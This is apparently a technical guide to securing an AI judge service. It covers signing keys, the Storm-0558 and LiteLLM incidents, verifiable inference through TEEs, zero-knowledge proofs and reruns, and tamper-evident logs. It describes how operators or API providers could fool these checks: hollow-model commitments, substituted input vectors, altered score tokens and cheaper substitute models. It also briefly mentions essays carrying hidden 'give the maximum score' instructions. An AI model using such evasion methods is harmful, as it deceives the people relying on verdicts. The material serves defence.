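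A long-lived key is also better for privacy because it needs no public record of each use. If the service records its certificates in a public log, competitors can see when the judge is working, and one certificate per verdict would also show how much it grades.

To check a verdict years after it was signed with a long-lived key, a reader needs the old public key and a reliable record of whether and when the operator revoked it. If the operator used a short-lived certificate, the reader instead needs proof of when the verdict was signed.

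Short-lived certificates suit model releases, which are rare and usually public. For signing verdicts, a key that stays inside an HSM and is replaced every month seems better, because the HSM makes the key hard to copy and the service can keep grading when an outside certificate authority is down.

### Rotation, revocation and trusted timestamps

Rotation means replacing a key on schedule, before anything goes wrong. With monthly rotation, each of the example judge's verdict keys would sign about 300,000 verdicts. The operator should destroy the old private key after rotation. It should keep publishing the old public key and state in each record which key signed it, so that readers can still check old verdicts.

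Revoking a key means announcing that verifiers should no longer trust it. This works only if they check for revoked keys, and some software doesn't, even when configured to. OSV's *CVE-2026-59818* (2026) describes such a flaw in etcd, the database Kubernetes usually uses to store a cluster's state. If an operator set up separate endpoints for two types of client traffic, one of them ignored the list of revoked certificates. Versions 3.5.32 and 3.6.13 fixed this. An operator can find similar faults by revoking a test key and trying it on every route into the service.

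Rejecting everything a revoked key signed would also discard legitimate verdicts, but trusted timestamps can save some of them. The judge service sends a digest of the signed record to an independent timestamp authority, which adds the time and signs both. This proves that the record existed by then. The time in the judge service's own record proves nothing after a key theft, because the thief can sign records with false times.

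A reader can keep accepting a record if its timestamp is before the earliest moment at which the key could have been stolen. Suppose the operator discovers a theft at the end of a 30-day month and can rule out any intrusion before day 12. The 110,000 verdicts with timestamps from the first 11 days remain acceptable. The other 190,000 are doubtful, though most are probably genuine, and the operator must decide which of them to grade again as part of the repair.

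The service can combine each hour's records under one digest and request 24 timestamps a day instead of one per verdict. It should request them promptly, because a timestamp obtained three days late proves only that the records existed by then.

### Post-quantum signatures

A large enough quantum computer could calculate private keys from the public keys of today's common signature methods, so an attacker could obtain any of these keys without breaking into the system that stores it. NIST standardized two replacements, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, in August 2024. Its draft transition plan from that year would disallow the current methods after 2035.

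Protecting the weights is more urgent than replacing signatures, because someone can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a powerful enough quantum computer exists. The 140 GB of encrypted weights are fairly safe, since quantum computers threaten AES with a 32-byte key much less. The release of the data key is more vulnerable, because a KMS often encrypts that key with an RSA public key, which a quantum computer could break. A developer who needs to keep the weights secret for ten years should ask the KMS provider when it will support post-quantum encryption for that step.

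The operator can protect old verdicts without re-signing each one. Before the current signature methods fail, it can obtain a timestamp with a post-quantum signature on a single digest of the whole archive. A later forger couldn't insert a verdict into that archive without changing the digest.

With the middle version of ML-DSA, each new verdict's signature would take up 3,309 bytes instead of 64. Signatures for 1,048,576 verdicts would need about 3.5 GB instead of 67 MB, which is still small next to the weights. The developer can already sign model releases with both an old and a new method. Verifiers then have to require both signatures, because if they accepted either one alone, a forger would only need to break the weaker method.

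### The theft of Microsoft's signing key

The rule for sorting verdicts after a theft depends on the date of the theft, which investigators may never find. In 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group associated with China, used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior US officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, investigated the case in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

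The key signed authentication tokens, which show an online service that a user has logged in, so the group could use it to make its own tokens. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in Microsoft's validation, tokens signed with it also gave access to business and government mailboxes. The Board concluded that the key and the flaw together gave the group access to "essentially any Exchange Online account", according to Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024). The attack affected 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms*.

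Microsoft created the key in 2016, and poor rotation left it active in 2023, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft slammed over security flaws that led to Chinese attack*. The company stopped rotating such keys by hand in 2021 after the manual process contributed to a major outage. That is a good reason to automate and rehearse rotation, with a period in which verifiers accept both the old and new keys.

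A customer, the US State Department, noticed the attack first. It detected suspicious email activity on 15 June 2023, according to ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*. Microsoft (2023) announced in July that it had invalidated the key.

How the group got the key is still unknown. In September 2023, Microsoft suggested that it had probably come from a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when it fails. The Board objected that this was only a theory, as ITPro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response* reports. Microsoft corrected its account in a March 2024 update to its *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023). Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024) quotes the Board calling the intrusion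 preventable.

If the example judge's operator couldn't date a theft, c would have to be the day the key was created. No timestamp could then show that a verdict signed with that key predated the theft. With monthly rotation, at most about 300,000 verdicts would be in doubt, compared with all 1,048,576 if the key were seven years old. An HSM would also have ruled out the crash-dump theory, because a key that never leaves the device can't appear in another program's memory.

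Software that checks verdicts could repeat Microsoft's validation mistake by accepting any certified key. Someone with a test key or the model-release key could then sign a verdict that the software would accept. The software has to check that the key's certificate permits verdict signing, or separating keys by role will give much less protection than it appears to.

### Provider keys and the LiteLLM flaws

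LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets programs call models from many companies through one interface. It stores a key for each provider, so a judge service that uses outside models may keep all its provider keys there. Infosecurity Magazine reports that on 13 October 2026 the security company Check Point published details of two flaws that put such keys at risk.

CVE-2026-35029 was a missing permission check. NIST's *CVE-2026-35029 Detail* (2026) reports that any user with a login could change the gateway's configuration and use those changes to run code on the server, read its files or take over privileged accounts. The severity score was 8.7 out of 10. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026), no setting could fix the flaw, so operators who couldn't update had to restrict who held a gateway key.

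CVE-2026-59823 let a user choose where the gateway sent a request. The gateway didn't validate the address, so a user who entered their own server's address could capture the provider's key, as ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* explains. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* gives its severity as 5.3. That seems low for a judge service, because whoever receives a redirected request can also answer it, and the service might record the answer as the outside model's verdict. A graded party should never be able to set the address, but an insider or someone with a stolen account might.

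LiteLLM had fixed both flaws months before Check Point published them. Clubic's *LiteLLM : deux failles permettaient de voler des clés API d'IA* reports that version 1.83.0 fixed the permission check and version 1.83.9, released on 17 April, fixed the redirection. But version 1.83.9 is no longer safe. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-84377* describes a flaw, published on 2 September, that again let users capture provider keys because the new checks did not cover addresses in nested parts of a request. NixOS lists 1.88.6 and 1.96.2 as the corrected versions.

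Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* reports more than 2,000 attempts between April and June 2026 to exploit this weakness by making decoy gateways send out their master key. Most used a variant of a 2024 flaw that the original fix didn't cover. Since fixes keep missing variants, the operator should also use a firewall that lets the gateway connect only to approved providers. A redirected request then can't reach the attacker's server.

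Check Point advises operators to rotate provider keys if there is any sign that unauthorized users reached the gateway before the update. The advice on CVE-2026-42271, a LiteLLM flaw that let users run commands on the server and that attackers were already exploiting, didn't depend on such a sign. Operators who couldn't update were told to block the affected functions, restrict network access and rotate the stored credentials, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026). Check Point's condition seems too lenient for a judge service. The operator should rotate the keys whenever a vulnerable version was accessible to anyone the operator doesn't fully trust, because replacing a key takes little work and a theft may leave no trace.

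An attack on LiteLLM's own release process eight days later supports the stricter rule. On 21 October, attackers published version 1.107.0 with code that stole credentials from every machine that installed it (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, 2026). About four and a half hours after the theft, they were testing stolen AWS credentials. Researchers told everyone who had installed that version to rotate their credentials, since removing it doesn't invalidate stolen keys.

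The attackers used three engineers' GitHub accounts, one to change and start the release, one to approve it and one to delete the records. The project required a second person's approval, but the attackers controlled the approver's account too. LiteLLM believes that the access tokens came from the logs of an internal gateway, which stored the full text of model responses. A judge service that stores its judge's raw output could collect secrets in the same way, so it should remove any credentials first.

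The operator should update the gateway first, or the new keys may leak through the same flaw. It should then create new keys with each provider, load them into the gateway and revoke the old keys with the provider, because deleting a key from the gateway doesn't stop a thief from using a copy. Finally, the operator should check each provider's usage records for requests that the judge service didn't make.

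## Proving which judge produced a verdict

If the signing keys are secure, a valid signature shows that a verdict came from the judge service, but the service may have signed a false one. An operator can run a cheaper model, write the declared judge's digest into the record, and sign it with the proper key. A reader who doesn't trust the operator needs evidence that the operator couldn't have fabricated. That evidence can come from protected hardware that reports what ran, a cryptographic proof that the score follows from the declared weights, or someone else who reruns the judge.

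### The verdict statement

Whichever method the service uses, it should establish that, for this request, this judge in this configuration, given this input, returned this score. This claim is the verdict statement, and leaving out any part of it allows a particular substitution. If the example judge gave an essay a 4 and the operator wants to show a 9, the operator could substitute whichever part the statement leaves out.

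| Missing field | How the operator can show a 9 |
|---|---|
| Digest of the weights | Run a more generous model |
| Digest of the configuration | Keep the weights but use a more lenient rubric |
| Digest of the input | Grade a better essay |
| Score | Attach any number to a genuine run |
| Request identifier | Reuse a 9 that the essay got in an earlier run |
| Version of the checking program | Send the reader to an old version that has a known flaw |

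Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested most of these substitutions in *VRMaaS*, which proposes a service that runs a reward model and returns a proof with each score. For comparison, they also tested an ordinary proof that covered only the calculation. That proof failed when they changed the score or damaged the proof itself, but it stayed valid when they substituted the request, the configuration, the weights, the checking program or the order of the proof's steps, or replayed an old result. VRMaaS rejected all eight attacks.

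The comparison used two tiny models, with one and two layers. Its result follows from the definitions, because a proof can't protect a field it doesn't contain, and Liao and colleagues accept that other proof systems could include the same fields. The result is still a useful warning against assuming that a valid proof covers a model's name stored next to it.

The VRMaaS request identifier is a hash of the service, the requester, the digests of the prompt and answer, a one-time value and the applicable policy. The one-time value has to be long and secret. Otherwise, someone who saw the identifier could guess a short answer and check the guess by recomputing the hash.

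If the judge's output is partly random, the operator can run it ten times and keep the best score, and the verdict statement for that run will still be complete and true. If one run in ten gives a 9, ten attempts will produce at least one 9 about 65% of the time. To prevent this, the requester should choose the one-time value, the judge should derive its random seed from the request identifier, and readers should accept only one verdict per identifier.

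### Running the judge in protected hardware

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents an early system for proving which model someone is using. It is designed to let an auditor test a secret model on secret data, and then let users confirm that they are talking to the tested model. The whole process runs in TEEs and has three steps.

1. **Prepare.** The model's owner loads the encrypted weights into a TEE. The TEE quantizes them and signs a statement that links the digest of the original to the digest of the smaller copy. An owner whose model already fits can skip this step.
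2. **Audit.** The owner loads the model, and the auditor loads a test program and its data. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, releases one overall result, and publishes a signed link between that result and the digests of the model, program and data.
3. **Use.** A new TEE loads the model and stops if its digest doesn't match the published one. With every reply, it signs a statement that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit result.

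For a judge, the last step produces most of the verdict statement, provided the prompt contains both the rubric and the answer. The first step also helps with quantized copies, because a reader who trusts the hardware doesn't need anyone to repeat the conversion. The audit step could support a claim about how often the judge agrees with human graders, since it ties the agreement rate to exact weights. The published protocols don't include replay protection or key rotation, so a judge service would have to add both.

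The prototype used AWS Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU, and a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

| Setup | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Same number of cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's summary compares the GPU with the plain processor. The GPU ran the model at 16 bits, so the comparison isn't quite like for like. The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%, and its price was higher mainly because it needed a larger machine. A judge that writes 200 tokens of reasoning would take almost two minutes in this enclave and one second on the GPU.

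Confidential GPUs have largely removed these costs, although published estimates of their overhead differ widely. Schnabl and colleagues expected it to be as low as five times. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites earlier benchmarks that put it below 7%, which would raise the GPU price from $0.12 to less than $0.13. The lower figure seems more credible because it was measured, but none of the measurements involved a judge. It may also not apply to the 16-bit version of the example judge, which needs several GPUs, whereas the 4-bit version fits on one. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that confidential GPUs couldn't yet work together on one model, so an operator using the 16-bit version should check whether the chosen hardware now allows it.

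Signing each verdict with the processor's key would also be slow. Duddu and He avoid this by having the TEE create an ordinary signing key in its memory. The hardware attests to that key once, and the TEE then uses it to sign every result. The TEE also hashes the weights only once, at startup. Another option is to combine many results in a Merkle tree and have the hardware sign the root. With 1,024 verdicts in a batch, each reader would need ten extra digests, or 320 bytes, to check one verdict, but would have to wait for the batch to fill.

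A key in the TEE's memory lacks the protection of an HSM, so a judge service should probably use two signatures. The TEE's key would sign the verdict statement, and the verdict-signing key in the KMS would then sign the complete record. Someone who stole only one of the keys couldn't forge a verdict, as long as readers check both signatures.

Duddu and He's system passes the main model's output to a second model that looks for leaked secrets, and sometimes to a third that rewrites the text. The TEE signs a separate statement for each model. A judge service needs the same chain of signed statements if anything processes the judge's output before the reader sees it, because a signature on the judge's raw text doesn't cover a score that a parser extracts outside the TEE.

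### A signed bundle for each grant proposal

Bicakci's design for grant evaluation applies this hardware to a judge and also tries to connect the verdict to the file that the applicant sent. For each proposal, the TEE signs a bundle that contains:

- digests of the original file, the cleaned text, the judge's full input (system prompt, rubric and cleaned text) and its output
- a measurement that covers the software, weights, rubric and prompt template
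- the hardware's signed report and a trusted timestamp
- the output itself

An auditor can then check that the hardware signature is valid, that the measurement matches a list of approved digests the agency published beforehand, and that the output and the original file match their digests. The auditor can also check that the timestamp comes from a trusted authority and predates any dispute. Because the auditor needs only the rubric's digest, the agency can keep the rubric secret from applicants, who might otherwise tailor their applications to it.

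The cleaning step runs outside the TEE. It removes metadata, comments and invisible characters, and it flags suspicious text such as an instruction to give the maximum score. If the operator used this step to drop a paragraph, all five checks would still pass. Bicakci argues that omitting text undetected would require breaking the hash function or the log, but this is true only if the auditor also repeats the cleaning.

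To repeat the cleaning, the auditor has to know which program did it, but the bundle doesn't include that program's digest. The design also calls for a report of everything suspicious the cleaner found, but the formal definition of the bundle omits it. A judge service should add digests of the program and the report to the bundle. It could also run the cleaner in a separate TEE from the judge.

If the agency maintains the list of approved digests, it can approve whatever judge it likes. Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep the list. The design is a proposal with no prototype or measured costs. It is meant to prove only that the approved judge and rubric produced a given output from a given text, not that the score was fair. The bundle also doesn't cover the funding decision, which a human panel makes after reading the judge's report.

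### Proving a score with cryptography

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. For a judge with secret weights, the operator first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights much as a digest does but also allows later proofs about them. The reader then trusts the mathematics behind the proof instead of a chip vendor. VRMaaS produces such a proof in five steps.

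1. The parties register the commitment to the weights, the checking program and the numerical configuration.
2. The operator runs the reward model in integer arithmetic and records every operation.
3. The operator's program proves that each operation is correct. It compares functions such as exponentials with published tables of values.
4. It proves that the weights in those operations are the committed ones.
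5. It packages the proof with the score and request identifier, and an auditor checks the package.

Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication. To check that C = AB without repeating the multiplication, the proof system represents each matrix by a polynomial (marked with a tilde) that takes the matrix's entries as values. It then tests the equation

C̃(u, v) = Σₖ Ã(u, k) B̃(k, v)

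at a random point (u, v). If even one entry of C is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials, and different polynomials of low degree agree at only a tiny fraction of points. Liao and colleagues put the combined chance of error from such checks below 2⁻²²⁰, not counting the risk that someone breaks the underlying cryptography.

Producing the proof and its package on one A100 GPU took from 49.8 seconds, for a model with 1 billion parameters and 256 tokens of text, to 206.1 seconds, for 8 billion parameters and 512 tokens. Proving that the weights were the committed ones took three-quarters of the longest time. Auditors needed 1.94 to 5.11 seconds to check a package. The production times are averages of one to five runs of an optimized program. Liao and colleagues give no complete time for the optimized program on the largest model with 1,024 tokens, but an earlier version took about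 92 minutes.

At 206 seconds each, proofs for the example judge's 10,000 daily verdicts would keep about 24 GPUs busy. That judge is also almost nine times the size of the largest model tested. Liao and colleagues suggest returning the score immediately and waiting for the proof before anyone acts on it. Proving only disputed verdicts and a random 1% of the rest would take less computation. A hundred proofs a day would take one GPU less than six hours at the measured speed. The operator would have to store the inputs and commit to every score before learning which verdicts the auditor had picked.

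Integer arithmetic also changes some of a judge's verdicts. Liao and colleagues compared the integer version with the original on 200 pairs of answers in each of 12 settings, and the two versions chose the same answer in 93.5% to 99% of pairs. For the largest model with 1,024 tokens, they agreed on 94% of pairs, and their scores differed by 2.33 points on average. The researchers' acceptance rule flagged this setting for retuning. In Shewale and colleagues' tests, 4-bit quantization reversed only 1.1% to 1.6% of preferences at a similar model size, though on different data.

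The integer version therefore has to be the declared judge, with its own benchmark results. If the service returned the original model's score but proved the integer version's score, the proof would not cover the score it returned.

The proof also starts only after the text has been turned into numbers, so it doesn't cover tokenization, the lookup that turns each token into a vector, or the choice of the last token, from which the model reads the score. The request identifier contains a digest of the answer, but nothing in the proof connects that digest to the vectors. An operator could name a weak essay in the record and feed in the vectors of a strong one. The researchers tested packages in which someone had changed the answer's digest afterwards, and the checks rejected them, but an operator who feeds in the wrong vectors from the start doesn't need to change the digest.

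Liao and colleagues acknowledge this omission. Until a later version fixes it, VRMaaS proves which weights produced the score but not which answer the score is for. To fix it, the proof would have to include the vector lookup. A reader allowed to see the answer could then run the tokenizer and compare the tokens.

VRMaaS also offers a shorter proof that a blockchain contract can check before releasing a payment. This proof covers only some of the checks, so the payment should also wait for an auditor to verify the full package. The system has so far worked only with reward models that return a single number. A judge that writes out its reasoning would need a proof that covers every token it generates.

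### Valid proofs about hollow models

Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, object that a valid proof may concern a model whose layers mostly do nothing. Each layer of a standard language model adds its result, F(x), to its input, x. If the layer's weights are all zero, F(x) is zero and x passes through unchanged. A provider can add six such layers to a six-layer model, commit to all twelve and advertise a twelve-layer model. The proof is valid because the twelve layers do produce that output, but the provider needs to run only the original six to get it.

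A second construction makes a model look wider. The provider copies the vector inside the model m times and arranges the weights so that each copy goes through the same calculation. The usual normalization step still works, because copying a list of numbers changes neither its mean nor its variance. In some models, the copying makes the final scores m times too large, so the provider divides them by m. The construction fails if the model marks word positions with a fixed formula that depends on its width, but many recent models don't use such a formula.

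Gong and colleagues disguised a model with 6 layers and a width of 512 as one with 12 layers and a width of 1,024. The disguised model still ran at the small model's speed, while a genuine model of the declared size took 2.4 times as long to read the prompt and 3.1 times as long to generate each token. However, proofs for the disguised model took about as long to produce as proofs for the genuine one. Since proving costs far more than running the model, the provider saves a meaningful amount only if customers rarely ask for proofs.

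The reviewers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper but doubted the attacker's motive. Users often choose models by output quality, so they might notice a large exaggeration, and a small one might save too little to be worthwhile. Gong and colleagues argue that even modest savings matter to a provider that answers enough requests.

The reviewers' doubt seems reasonable for a judge, because a reader cares more about accurate scores than about the number of layers. But their objection points to a more serious problem, which is that a commitment shows only that the operator used the same weights every time, not that the weights are good. An operator that chooses its own secret weights could commit to a judge that favours the operator's products, and every proof would still be valid.

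The attack works only when the prover chooses secret weights that nobody compares with a reference. If a separate developer trained the example judge, the developer could compute the commitment from the released weights and sign it alongside the manifest. The operator then couldn't substitute a hollow or biased model. If one company is both developer and operator, an outside auditor could benchmark the committed weights in a TEE, as in *Attestable Audits*, and a hollow judge would score poorly. Gong and colleagues also considered requiring proof that the weights aren't all zero, but an attacker could probably find non-zero weights that save as much computation.

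### Running the judge again

An auditor who has the weights, configuration and input can grade the answer again. This needs no special hardware and takes about as much compute as the original grading. If the record contains a 9 and the auditor gets a 4 every time, the record is almost certainly false. Small differences are harder to interpret because the same judge can give different scores to the same answer, even with its temperature set to zero.

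The cause is rounding. A computer stores each number with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 can store only even numbers between 256 and 512. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and 256 + 2 = 258. Engines usually add at higher precision, which makes the differences much smaller but doesn't remove them.

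Batching can change the order of the additions. An engine processes several requests together to use the GPU efficiently, and it may split the sums differently depending on the number of requests. The model can therefore compute slightly different numbers for the same essay at busy and quiet times, although no text passes between requests. A different GPU type or engine version can have the same effect.

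For a reward model, these differences usually affect only the last decimal places of the score. A judge that writes text can change more, because when two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one it picks. Everything it writes afterwards builds on that word, so the final score may change too.

The auditor can limit this by feeding the recorded output back through the judge and checking whether each word was a likely choice. An early difference then doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. This is also faster than generating the text again, because the judge can process all the words at once.

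Activation fingerprints let the auditor compare more than the score. While the judge grades an answer, the engine saves a compact summary of the model's intermediate values, and the auditor later checks that a rerun gives nearly the same summary. This can expose a cheaper model that happened to return the same score. The operator has to hand over the fingerprints before it knows which verdicts the auditor will check. Otherwise, it could run the real judge only for those. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) names TOPLOC, DiFR, FSSL and SVIP as examples of fingerprint and rerun methods. These methods work only if the auditor has the weights, the full input and the random seed.

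An auditor who reruns many verdicts can first measure how often reruns differ when the operator is honest, then allow for that rate. In the decision-model study described earlier, changing the inference software altered about ten of 1,200 decisions, or 0.83%. If the example judge behaved the same way, 1,000 reruns would produce about 8 mismatches with an honest operator. If the operator instead sent a tenth of the answers to a cheaper judge that disagrees with the real one 15% of the time, the auditor would expect about 22. By treating 14 or more mismatches as evidence of substitution, the auditor would catch this operator about 97% of the time and wrongly accuse an honest one less than 5% of the time.

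The operator can make reruns more consistent by fixing the GPU type, engine version and batch size, and the configuration should record all three. Engineers can also write the calculations so that the order of additions never depends on the batch, though the model usually runs more slowly as a result. The operator can then compare outputs exactly on identical hardware, and a single mismatch is strong evidence that something is wrong.

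### Judges behind another company's API

If the judge belongs to another company, the operator of the judge service can only send and receive text, and has no weights to hash, protect or rerun. Song lists ways the provider could save money without the operator seeing the change, including using a smaller model, lower precision, a shorter context, a different hidden prompt or less reasoning, or returning a stored reply to a similar request.

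The operator can still take precautions. It should buy access directly from the provider, since some resellers substitute models. It should request a dated version of the model, if the provider offers one, and keep every request and raw response. It should also have the judge grade the same set of answers each week. A sudden change in those scores shows that something about the judge has changed, though not what. The operator should mix these answers in with ordinary requests, because a provider that recognised them could send only those to the genuine model.

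Statistical tests for model substitution compare many responses with a reference. Gong and colleagues describe tests based on output distributions, token ranks or probabilities, and response times. These tests are most useful when the weights or an official version are available for comparison. An operator can therefore test a reseller against the provider's own service, but can test that service only against its past behaviour. Like *API-TAIL*, these tests can miss some substitutes and can't settle a dispute over one score.

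Song rejects signed receipts from the provider because the provider is the party under suspicion. In a judge service, the operator is also under suspicion, because it passes on the provider's answer and could change it. A signed receipt from the provider covering the request, the response and the model's name would let readers detect such a change and would stop the operator from inventing a call. Readers would still have to trust the provider about what it ran.

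FlashProve-Next is meant to remove the need for that remaining trust. The provider publishes one commitment to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rule for choosing words. It runs the model normally and records the values that pass between operations. It then commits to this record and proves that randomly chosen pieces of the calculation are correct within a rounding tolerance. Each check starts from recorded values, so rounding errors don't build up from one piece to the next. The provider can keep its usual arithmetic and batching, and doesn't need the separate integer model that VRMaaS uses.

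If a fraction σ of the calculation is wrong, k random checks all miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. With the default σ of 0.5 and 105 checks, the probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A dishonest provider could discard a failed proof and try again, so Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, which leaves a chance of about 2⁻⁴¹ that one of them passes. Lowering σ to 0.1 would require 691 checks instead of 105, and the proof would take about 6.6 times as much work.

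These defaults suit customers who worry about paying for a large model and getting a small one, but they don't suit a judge. A provider can replace just under half of the words in every response and still pass, and a judge's score may be a single word. Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output by a provider that has done the full calculation, but a dishonest provider would turn a 4 into a 9 this way. A version for judges should always check the word that carries the score, instead of leaving it to chance.

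FlashProve-Next is also far from ready for a large judge. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU, in a mode that accepts a higher chance of error and takes its random choices from an outside source. Song reports a proof in 1.49 seconds for a model with 30 billion parameters, but that proof used public pieces of the weights and appears to cover only one part of the full statement. Checking an 8 MB proof takes about 10 milliseconds. Song tested the tolerances on almost four million pieces of honest calculation from five models, and none failed. But a customer can't use the method until the provider adopts it.

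### Choosing a route

| Route | Whom or what the reader has to trust | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential GPU | Chip vendor, whoever can open the server, and whoever approves the software | Less than 7% extra in the benchmarks that Duddu and He cite | Almost none per verdict |
| VRMaaS | Cryptography, whoever registers the weights, and the operator for the input | 50 to 206 seconds of GPU time per verdict, for up to 8 billion parameters | One to four minutes |
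| Rerun by an auditor | The auditor, who sees the weights and answers | About one extra grading per check | Any time while the inputs survive |
| FlashProve-Next | Cryptography and the rounding tolerances | 450 seconds of GPU time for 0.6 billion parameters | Several minutes |
| Statistical tests of an API | The reference used for comparison | Often hundreds of requests | Until enough responses accumulate |

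Reruns are the best choice for a judge with public weights because they take little compute and anyone allowed to see the answers can do them. The operator of a secret judge should use a confidential GPU on a server run by a party with no stake in the scores, and let an auditor rerun a random sample of verdicts under a confidentiality agreement. These two safeguards fail in different ways. Someone who opens the server and forges the hardware's report can make a substitute look like the approved judge, but the substitute's scores will still differ from the auditor's.

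Proofs make sense today mainly for small reward models whose scores decide large payments, where a few minutes' delay hardly matters. Even then, someone has to confirm separately that the judge received the answer it was supposed to score. If the judge is available only through another company's API, the service should tell its readers that it can't prove which model produced a score. For high-stakes decisions, it should use a judge whose weights it can hold.

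## Tamper-evident logs of verdicts

Even a verdict backed by sound evidence can later be deleted from the database, or replaced by one with a different score and a new, valid signature. Signatures can't prevent this, because readers can't tell from a signature on one record whether others are missing. To expose deletions and replacements, the service should add every verdict to a log whose existing entries nobody can change or remove without outsiders being able to detect it.

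### The verdict record

The service should write one record for each grading attempt, including attempts that fail.

| Field | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Format version | Version of the record's layout | Keeps old records readable after the layout changes |
| Sequence number | A counter that the gateway raises by one for each request | Makes a missing record visible |
| Request identifier | A hash that includes the requester's one-time value | Ties the score to one request |
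| Registration | Log position of the entry that announced the run | Shows what the operator planned before seeing a score |
| Inputs | Digests of the original file and the extracted text | Lets the graded party check which answer the judge received |
| Judge | Root digest of the developer's manifest | Identifies the weights |
| Configuration | Root digest of the operator's manifest | Identifies the rubric, precision, engine and parser |
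| Random seed | The seed for this run | Lets an auditor repeat the grading |
| Raw output | Digest of everything the judge wrote | Lets an auditor extract the score again |
| Result | The score or a digest of it, and a status such as "completed", "failed" or "cancelled" | Keeps unsuccessful attempts in the count |
| Times | Arrival and completion | Reveals long delays between the two |
| Evidence | Digest of the remote attestation report or proof, if there is one | Links the record to evidence of what ran |
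| Key identifier and signature | The verdict-signing key and its signature | Shows which service issued the record |

All this fits in the 600 bytes assumed earlier for the example judge. The answer and the judge's full output stay in ordinary encrypted storage. If the operator loses that storage, the log still proves that a verdict existed, but nobody can check what the judge read or wrote.

Records, like manifests, need a canonical form. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) warns that two systems may hash different bytes for the same event. For example, scores of 8 and 8.0 are equal but have different digests. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a system that logs the actions of AI agents, avoids this problem by using deterministic CBOR, a binary format with fixed rules for ordering fields and writing numbers.

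### Salting short answers and scores

As with the request identifier, anyone can guess a short input and check the guess by hashing it. If scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, ten hashes are enough to identify the score behind any plain digest. A bid in whole dollars up to $10 million takes at most ten million hashes, which one processor core can compute in a few seconds.

A random salt prevents this. For a field x, the service chooses a random 32-byte value s and records

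c = H(s ‖ x)

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings of bytes. Someone who guesses x correctly still can't confirm the guess without s. The service stores the salt with the answer, outside the log. To disclose the field, it gives the reader both x and s, and the reader recomputes c. The operator can't later claim that c stood for a different score, because that would require two inputs with the same digest.

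Each field needs its own salt so that the operator can reveal a score without making the answer guessable. A new salt for each record also hides whether two people submitted the same text. The judge and configuration digests should stay unsalted because readers have to compare them with published values.

Salting matters even if the operator never publishes the records, because the proofs described below contain digests of other people's records. Without a salt, a recipient who guessed every field of a neighbouring record could confirm its score.

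### The hash chain

The simplest tamper-evident log links each record to the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record i, hᵢ is the chain's digest after that record, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. If someone changes record 500,000, its digest changes, and so does every later one.

A hash chain alone doesn't stop the operator of the example judge from altering old verdicts, because the operator could recompute the last 548,577 digests in about a second. The chain protects old verdicts only if someone outside the operator's control holds a later digest to compare. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a chain without further protection exposed edits and deletions at nine of ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. It missed them at the last position because no later event contained that event's digest.

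Schneier and Kelsey proposed a stronger version in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). After each entry, the logging machine replaces its secret key with a hash of that key and erases the old one, so an intruder can't forge entries from before the break-in. An operator who secretly kept the first key could still forge those entries. The method also can't guarantee that anything the machine logs after an intruder takes control is genuine.

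A chain is also inconvenient for readers. To show that the example judge's first verdict is in the chain, the operator would have to send data for each later record, which comes to about 34 MB even at one 32-byte digest per record.

### The Merkle tree and inclusion proofs

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) showed how a tree of digests makes such proofs short. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) applied the idea to public logs of website certificates. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which presents a system for recording AI agents' actions, traces current designs to these works.

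The leaves of the tree are digests of the records, and each node above them is a digest of two digests below:

leaf = H(0x00 ‖ record)

node = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

The extra byte at the start (0 for a leaf, 1 for a node) prevents anyone from passing off a pair of digests as a record. The digest at the top is the root.

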